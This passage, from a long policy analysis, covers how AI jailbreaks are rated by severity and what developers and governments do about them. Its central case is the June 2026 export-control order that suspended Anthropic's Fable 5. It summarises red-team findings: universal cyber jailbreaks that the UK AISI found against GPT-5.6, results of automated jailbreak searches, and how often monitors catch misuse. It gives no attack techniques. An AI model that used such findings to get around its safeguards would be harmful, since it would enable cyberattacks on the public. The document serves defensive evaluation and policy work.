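Other measures cover more subjects but leave out some of what CJS includes. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, rates them from 0 to 10 with its JEF score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how well it works across subjects, and how dangerous the outputs are. For anthrax, the test checks the answer for particular production steps and technical values, and a researcher must score at least 70% to submit the result for a bounty.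 Such a test is quick and consistent, but it can give credit for details that are wrong or available in a library.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Dollar figures can be compared across very different subjects and are easier to check than a score for "ease". But the leaderboard ranks whole sets of safeguards, so a developer can't use it to decide which of two reported jailbreaks to fix first. A cheap jailbreak may also be fairly harmless.

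The other common criticism is that Anthropic's draft sets no deadline for repairing a CJS-3 jailbreak and no level at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government may step in. Two sides could agree on the level and still have June's argument about how to respond. Given what happened with CVSS deadlines, though, it may be worth testing the scores before attaching obligations to them. Anthropic also presents the scale mainly as a shared language.

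### Where the scale stands in December 2026

Anthropic published CJS as an early draft and asked for criticism from universities, companies, civil society and governments. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. One of these partners employs the researchers who reported the June jailbreak, so it is helping to decide how future jailbreaks are rated.

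The Frontier Model Forum took the next public step. Its *Publications* page listed nothing on jailbreak severity up to the end of July, but on 10 November Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all belong to the Forum, so its proposal is more likely than CJS to become a common standard.

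It is still a proposal, however. As of early December, no developer or government appeared to have committed to using either scale. CAISI does not appear to have published its own, and OpenAI does not appear to have a separate scale for jailbreaks. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes what a model can do. CJS-4 is also called "Critical", but it describes what a jailbreak gives an attacker, so a jailbreak of a model at OpenAI's "Critical" level could easily be CJS-0.

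Resilient Cyber mainly fears that every company and regulator will end up with its own severity scale. Existing scales can already give conflicting results. If a prompt gets textbook hacking advice out of a dozen companies' models, the number of models raises its JEF score, but it is rated CJS-0 because it provides no capability gain.

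## When does a developer patch, limit or withdraw a model?

Once a developer has confirmed a jailbreak and estimated its severity, most of its possible responses leave the model running. Withdrawing the model stops every attacker who relies on the technique, but it also cuts off all honest users. Less drastic responses affect fewer people but leave more risk.

### Responses in order of cost

The easiest response is to act against the accounts that used the jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, lists several steps short of a ban. OpenAI can watch an account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, or remove its access to advanced biology and cyber abilities. Businesses that serve many people through OpenAI's programming interface can label each person's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole business.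 Account enforcement works best while few people know the technique, because anyone else who learns it can still use it. OpenAI calls such enforcement a "coarse tool" that may flag some defenders.

Retraining a classifier protects against everyone who tries the technique, including people the developer has never noticed. It takes longer and causes more false alarms for honest users. Anthropic chose this response to the Amazon finding.

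A developer that doesn't yet understand a technique can widen the safety margin while it investigates, but a wider margin can also affect plainly harmless requests. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after Fable 5's launch, though it soon got a normal answer. OpenAI also started cautiously with Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. A wide margin is less useful against a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look clearly harmless.

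The developer can also send a whole class of requests to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic was still routing Fable 5 users' questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and it acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research. With this approach, the classifier only has to recognise the subject, which is easier than judging the user's intentions, but everyone who works in that field loses access to the stronger model for those questions.

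Some users who lose access to a model can regain it if the developer limits access to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 from the start. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, when many defenders were complaining that leading models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Vetting is slow, though, and it favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. Vetted users can also misuse the model or lose control of their accounts, so OpenAI still monitors them.

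Withdrawing a model is the most disruptive response, especially after people have begun to depend on it. Delaying a release is much less disruptive. Days before introducing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests, and nobody outside the company had to rebuild a product as a result.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

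Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing the most severe risks from their models. The companies are fairly precise about which abilities make a model dangerous, but much vaguer about what they will do if safeguards fail after release. None of them states how much evidence would make it withdraw a model.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a table of dangerous abilities and the protections each one requires. The table covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage their users, and automated research. It has no row for cyberattacks, and none of the changes that Anthropic lists for July concerned them, so the policy in force in June had the same gap. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law.

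The row on biological weapons comes closest to a rule about jailbreaks. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require showing that the safeguards are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably". By that standard, a jailbreak that works every time and survives each patch would undermine the argument, while a narrow one that the developer quickly blocks probably wouldn't. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if its competitors don't. It promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment.

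Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for each level of danger. Anthropic dropped these lists for future models because it found them too rigid. It concedes that developers may now disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model with "High" cyber abilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse.

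OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Such a condition could trigger withdrawal. One example might be testers finding a universal jailbreak that OpenAI couldn't block within a week, but the framework itself gives no examples. When an incident occurs, response teams establish its cause, scope and impact and act "if necessary".

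When OpenAI can't rule out that a model's abilities have crossed a danger threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if they had. It doesn't promise to treat a reported jailbreak as severe until tests show otherwise.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists finding and patching jailbreaks as a possible safeguard. A model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a structured argument that its remaining risk is acceptable. If an incident after release leads to a material change in the safety case, internal reviewers must assess the case again. They may consider what other public models can do, as Anthropic did in June when it argued that the Amazon finding was nothing new. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises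 the company for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

The vagueness is understandable because jailbreaks differ so much. Under a fixed rule, such as withdrawing a model after ten confirmed harmful answers, developers would shut down some models over trivial findings and leave others online during an emergency. But without any rule, a developer has to set its standard of evidence during a crisis, when it has the most to lose from a strict standard.

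On 30 June, Anthropic came closer to defining a trigger for action. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, it promised to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

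Anthropic didn't specify the mitigations or set a time limit for confirming severity, and it made no similar promise for less severe jailbreaks. The example also sets a very high threshold, since damage would already be under way by the time a jailbreak met it. The pledge doesn't cover the period before anyone has confirmed the severity, which is when Anthropic and the government were arguing in June about what to do.

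### The request of 12 June

Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which relies largely on Politico's reporting. They included Treasury Secretary Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them the problem was limited and specific. Nolan, also citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

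David Sacks describes a request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, while Anthropic describes a 90-minute deadline. These accounts could both be true, since officials may have asked for a fix first and set the deadline when Amodei refused.

A proper fix was no longer possible by the deadline, because nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. Anthropic might have managed a cruder measure, such as sending every cybersecurity-related request to Opus 4.8. Axios, Nolan and NDTV don't mention either side proposing such a partial measure.

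Amodei based his refusal on the claim that the finding was narrow. Anthropic also told officials that the finding didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Testers keep finding narrow jailbreaks in every leading model, so all of these models would have to go offline if one such jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. A model withdrawn over one jailbreak could return after a patch and then have to go offline again when someone found another.

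Such a rule would also discourage developers from looking for and reporting jailbreaks. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the government's action could make AI companies less open with it about their models.

These are good arguments against withdrawing a model over a finding that everyone knows is narrow, but on 12 June officials didn't accept that this finding was narrow. Amodei was asking them to trust the developer's assessment of its own product when no outside body had published a test of it.

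The officials wanted a pause while the facts were uncertain. A developer can put a model back online in a few hours, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. NDTV relayed a senior White House official's statement that the export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with ...".

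OpenAI later adopted a similar rule for its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. If the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything dangerous is happening.

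A paused training run, however, mostly inconveniences the company that runs it, while pausing Fable 5 affected customers worldwide. OpenAI's alerts also come from its own monitoring. If any outside report could take a public model offline until someone disproved it, a competitor or prankster could shut down a product with one alarming email. Officials had more reason to listen to Amazon, which has skilled researchers and had invested heavily in Anthropic.

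### When to withdraw a model during the check

A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides were really disagreeing about. Suppose a developer is checking a report and has to decide whether the model should stay online in the meantime. Let:

- *p* be the probability that the report is severe;
- *H* be the harm that attackers would do each day if it is severe and the model stays online;
- *C* be the cost of withdrawing the model for a day.

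Leaving the model online costs *p* × *H* a day on average. Withdrawing it costs *C*. Withdrawal is therefore better if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / *H*

With invented figures of $20 million for *C* and $400 million for *H*, the threshold is 5%. The developer should then withdraw the model if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the report is severe, even if it thinks the report is probably wrong.

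Suppose the developer can also send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. This costs $2 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm, or $320 million. It is worth doing if *p* is above 2/320, or about 0.6%, so the developer should act on much weaker evidence than it would need for a withdrawal.

The partial measure also makes full withdrawal harder to justify. With the measure in place, withdrawing the model would cost another $18 million a day and prevent only the remaining $80 million of harm. It would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 18/80, or 22.5%. The average daily cost of each choice, counting both the harm and the cost of the response, is as follows:

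| Probability that the report is severe | Leave the model alone | Partial measure | Withdraw | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2 million | $2.4 million | $20 million | Leave alone |
| 3% | $12 million | $4.4 million | $20 million | Partial measure |
| 10% | $40 million | $10 million | $20 million | Partial measure |
| 30% | $120 million | $26 million | $20 million | Withdraw |

At 10%, a developer that considered only the two extremes would withdraw the model and lose twice as much as it needed to. This makes it more regrettable that the June talks apparently included no middle option.

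*H* should include only harm that the withdrawal would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, *H* is close to zero, even if the output looks frightening. *C* should include both lost sales and the flaws that defenders fail to find while the model is offline. Some losses don't grow evenly from day to day. A customer who moves to a competitor on the first day may never return, so even a very short withdrawal can be expensive.

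Nobody had reliable figures for any of this on 12 June. Anthropic evidently thought *p* was tiny. Officials may have thought the same and still wanted a withdrawal if they believed *H* was enormous. At $40 billion a day, the threshold in the example would fall from 5% to 0.05%. Such officials need evidence about the worst thing the technique could unlock, and an assurance that the report is probably minor won't persuade them.

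The developer should also repeat the calculation as test results come in. If Opus 4.8 reproduces every output in the report during the first afternoon, *p* falls, and the developer might be able to restore a model that evening after withdrawing it in the morning.

### Checking that a fix works

To verify a patch, a developer reruns the reported technique against both the old and new safeguards. The test has to include the old safeguards because, if the technique fails against both, the testers may have copied it incorrectly. They should then try reworded versions and related techniques that the developer didn't use to train the classifier. Finally, they run ordinary requests through the new classifier to count the extra false alarms.

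Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but does not say how many attempts that figure is based on. It says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

A tester needs about 299 attempts, all blocked, to support a 99% block rate with 95% confidence. A classifier that let 1% of attempts through would block 299 in a row just under 5% of the time. The same calculation applies to rerunning a jailbreak that works 1% of the time.

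If one attempt gets through, the tester needs 473 attempts in total to support the same claim, and if two get through, the tester needs 628. Supporting a 99.9% block rate takes 2,995 attempts with none getting through. These figures again assume that the attempts are independent.

Even if the 99% block rate is accurate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic claims that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to be useful. That claim is at least as important as the block rate, and testers can check it only by grading those answers.

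The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic hasn't said how many more. A small increase would affect many people. If programmers sent Fable 5 ten million requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.1% of them, it would block 10,000 more harmless requests every day.

CAISI provided the outside check by testing the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gives no figures from these tests. The description is odd if it applies to the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap. CAISI's reported verdict still makes it harder to argue that Fable 5 was unsafe to use before the patch.

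OpenAI has published more detail about a fix of its own. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI reports these results for Sol:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
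| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly weakened the model, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could have used nearly all of its abilities. The last two rows show how well the fix worked against this one attack only, and human testers were finding others.

### The universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

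The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's release in July. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without seeming to make it less capable. Judged by breadth alone, these findings were much more serious than anything made public about Amazon's findings.

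After each round of testing, OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks the institute had reported and changed its safeguards, and the institute tested again. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to block each reported jailbreak. It released the models even though the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the reasoning of the AI system that checks for dangerous answers, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer to find the same jailbreaks. OpenAI gives trusted testers this access so that they find the weak points before attackers do.

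OpenAI also argues that an attacker must complete a series of steps to cause severe harm, and that its safeguards can interrupt the attack at several points. One safeguard, a monitor that reads conversations in real time, caught about 81% of the dangerous cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test. That rate would be poor for a single barrier, but the monitor is more useful as one of several. The company thinks wide access helps defenders more than attackers for now, because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

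OpenAI had handled the previous model, GPT-5.5, in much the same way. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI says it also worked to block the jailbreaks reported for GPT-5.6, but it does not say that the institute confirmed the final fixes. It has promised the institute more testing.

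OpenAI had an easier decision than Anthropic because it received these reports before launch and could fix the problems without taking anything away from customers. The models' capabilities also differed. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", and in its tests the models couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. In June, an administration official told Axios that the government was worried about models at the level of Mythos or above. On that view, a narrow gap in the safeguards of a very capable model can be more alarming than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one.

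## What must a government establish before it orders a restriction?

In June 2026, US law had no procedure for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, so the government used export controls, which depend on where a technology is going and who might use it there. In the letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions, neither of which mentions jailbreaks or safeguards. Officials could in principle satisfy both without showing that Amazon's finding was severe.

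### How an is-informed letter works

Most export rules apply to everyone who sells a certain kind of product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can also use an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first.

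BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters usually concern particular customers, and BIS often follows them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

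Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. He named the risk that worried him but did not give the facts behind it. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy of his letter and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary (NewsTimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

A company that receives such a letter can hardly delay complying until it finds out whether the letter is valid. Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought this one was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he was right, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online for everyone, but its executives would have risked prosecution over a disputed reading of the law.

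### Technology essential to national security

Lutnick's first ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies that the government has identified as essential to national security. The Secretary can do so through "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a licence.

The government must first identify the technology through a process involving the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The departments draw on public and classified information, and the process must include a public notice and comment period.

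On the most natural reading, an interim control lets Commerce act before it has written a regulation, but not before the government has identified the technology. The law allows interim controls only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the part that requires a public consultation. The government could fairly object on practical grounds that an interim control is of little use if it has to wait for a consultation. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so no earlier practice settled the question.

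The process also requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how well controls would limit its spread. For this they need something like the comparison test that Anthropic ran on Amazon's finding. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in that test, but the test covered only the outputs in Amazon's report, and the government would have to assess the whole model.

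### Diversion to military intelligence

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is "an unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item for, or divert it to, military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries under stricter US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* gives the full text.

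The definitions are fairly narrow. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use means developing, operating or repairing certain military equipment to support such an organisation. If the GRU used a jailbreak of Fable 5 to find a way into a power company's network, that would count, but a criminal gang using the same jailbreak to extort money from a hospital would not, unless it was working for such an organisation.

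The word "unacceptable" has no definition. BIS does not have to estimate how likely diversion is or how much harm it would do, and it doesn't have to show that the exporter knows of any plan to divert the item. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the finding against Anthropic had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported hacking abilities. That argument rests on the abilities themselves, so a jailbreak is relevant only because it could give a hostile agency easier access to them through the public product.

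The rule concerns a short list of countries, so it is harder to explain why it led to a restriction on Canadians and Germans. The government can point out that a user in Toronto could pass answers to someone in Beijing, or that a user in Beijing could pretend to be in Toronto. The regulation covers diversion, so a restriction beyond the listed countries isn't absurd. But Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

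The regulation also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, because BIS reviews applications for these licences with a "presumption of denial". Once officials had found an unacceptable risk, Anthropic had to overcome that presumption to get a licence, without knowing what evidence it had to rebut.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Even if the risk is well-founded, the government must also show that something is being exported. Sending a copy of a model to a computer in Germany would be an ordinary export. The law also recognises deemed exports, which happen inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

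A company can make a deemed export even if no one opens a chatbot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses to check their internal tools. A sales platform or coding tool might automatically send a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without the employee knowing.

But the rule on deemed exports applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Whether Anthropic releases anything when a foreign user sends Fable 5 a question depends on what exactly the government is controlling. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*):

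| What the government controls | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model | Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who could get such outputs | The letter named two models and no particular outputs |
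| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology. But restricting only the weights would have left Fable 5 online for the public while preventing some of Anthropic's own researchers from working on a fix.

The government has a more promising argument about the model's outputs. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and a working attack program might qualify. There is also less doubt about whether a release has occurred, because the user receives the output. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick didn't say which controlled items the outputs would help anyone develop. Commerce would also be restricting answers that the model hadn't yet generated.

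Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would therefore have to be justified as a precaution. If Fable 5's safeguards reliably block dangerous outputs, there is little reason to keep foreigners from using it for harmless requests, such as recipes. If the safeguards are weak, the government can argue that only a complete ban will keep dangerous outputs from foreign users. The severity of Amazon's jailbreak would therefore matter legally, although neither provision mentions jailbreaks.

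BIS's past statements are the main obstacle to treating all remote use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that people who use software over the internet without receiving the technology or source code are not receiving an export. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release either, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

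In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the letter take this as evidence that BIS doesn't have the power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Access to a model probably shouldn't count as a release just because users can copy the model's abilities by distillation, though Commerce could argue that it should. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

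The comparison is good but imperfect, because Anthropic itself has repeatedly complained that Chinese developers distil its models. Commerce's bigger problem is that the argument applies equally to Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, which stayed online. The argument also has little to do with Amazon's finding, which concerned software vulnerabilities.

The regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely to the public, and Harvard Law Review considers this exemption a plausible defense. But Anthropic would have found it awkward to claim the exemption while also arguing that its users never receive the model.

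### Kessler's account of the decision

BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler testified at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs budget hearing in July that there had been no interagency review of the order and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but Kessler said they don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter.

His answer is well supported under section 744.22(b), because that section leaves the decision to BIS. It is weaker under section 4817, under which those same departments are supposed to help identify the technology.

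Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the reports. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI.

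No CAISI assessment from before the order appears to be public. The only reported CAISI verdict is its praise for Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic relayed. That doesn't sound like grounds for a shutdown, although CAISI may have given officials a different assessment of what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If so, officials either had new evidence by 12 June or had changed their minds about the evidence they already had.

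### Congress asks for the evidence

Four members of the House, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had already asked for the evidence on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied. They sent twelve questions, requested a reply by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary.

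Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. Officials' other statements answer some of the questions:

| Question | Public answer by early December |
|---|---|
| What is the factual basis for an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use? | None |
| Which technical evaluations and red-team reports support the finding, and who prepared them? | Kessler named CAISI, but the government has not published an evaluation |
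| Do other models, including ones anyone can download, have the same capability? | An unnamed official told Axios that other models did not exceed Mythos's level. Commerce has published no comparison |
| Did the department follow the interagency and public notice process? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and that none was needed |
| Was the developer first asked to pause or fix the model, and was it given the facts? | Officials say they asked for hours. Anthropic says it received no specific details |
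| What would have to happen before the department lifted the requirement? | No general test |

The last question mattered most to Anthropic in June, because the company couldn't know when it had done enough. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again after he "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic made several commitments. Another developer could guess from this that a new classifier, outside tests and a promise to cooperate would help, but couldn't tell how strong the safeguards would have to be.

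Comparing the model with others also helps test whether the government is treating companies equally. If officials restrict one model because it can do something dangerous, they should be able to explain why another model that can do the same thing stays online. They may have a good reason, such as better monitoring or fewer users, but they need to have compared the models first.

### Speed and secrecy, or notice and reasons

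The government has a reasonable case for acting quickly and in private. If it announced a restriction two weeks ahead, attackers would have two weeks to exploit the model. A detailed public explanation could help others find the jailbreak. Some evidence may be classified, for instance if a spy agency has learned that a foreign military is already trying the technique. If officials had to prove the danger in public first, they would sometimes act too late.

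But none of this explains why officials should keep their reasons from the developer. Anthropic had built the model and had already seen a report of the jailbreak, so a confidential written explanation would have revealed little to anyone who could misuse it. The engineers would have learned what to fix. If the officials had a different technique in mind from the one in the report, Anthropic would also have found out immediately.

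Written reasons also protect against favouritism, because without a stated standard it is difficult to tell a justified restriction from retaliation. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Anthropic had reason to worry about such decisions, since it was already in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

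Commerce could also give the public some reasons without describing a jailbreak technique. Just Security suggests guidance on the nature of the threat, what a developer must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to face similar restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing temporary category in its control list to publish the technical thresholds it considers concerning. Officials could still act first in an emergency, but developers would have some idea of what counts as an emergency.

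### What the courts can review

People who think a US agency has acted without good evidence usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn an arbitrary decision. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from that law, including its rules on public notice and court review, so a judge usually can't review whether the government had enough evidence.

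A challenger can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument is hard to win. In 2022, in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend restrictions on a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on an export blacklist. The court required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and specific command in the law.

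By that standard, Anthropic would have failed if it had argued that the Amazon report described only simple tasks. The argument that remote use is not an export would have had a better chance, but a judge might still have decided that the law was too unclear for the violation to be obvious.

Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, though not always. In August, a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for keeping Claude out of its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case was about export controls, so they are only a rough guide to how judges would have treated the June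 order.

A company other than Anthropic challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

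Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the sanctions law protects so that people can exchange books, films and news across borders.

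Harvard Law Review says the export regulations lack the sanctions law's protection for informational materials. But section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use that section against technology described in the sanctions provision that contains this protection. Legion's argument may therefore be stronger against Lutnick's first ground than it looks, if a judge accepts that an AI model counts as informational material.

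The government could point out that its order never barred Americans from using Fable 5, and that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. Legion could reply that officials knew, or should have known, that this would happen.

A more serious problem for Legion was that Lutnick withdrew the controls one week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case when there is no longer an order to cancel. They make an exception if the defendant could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick had expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls. No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December, so whether remote use of a model is an export remains open.

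### What the June executive order allows

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the president had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, federal agencies must set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its release. Developers and officials can also jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and it doesn't authorise the government to block a release or withdraw a model.

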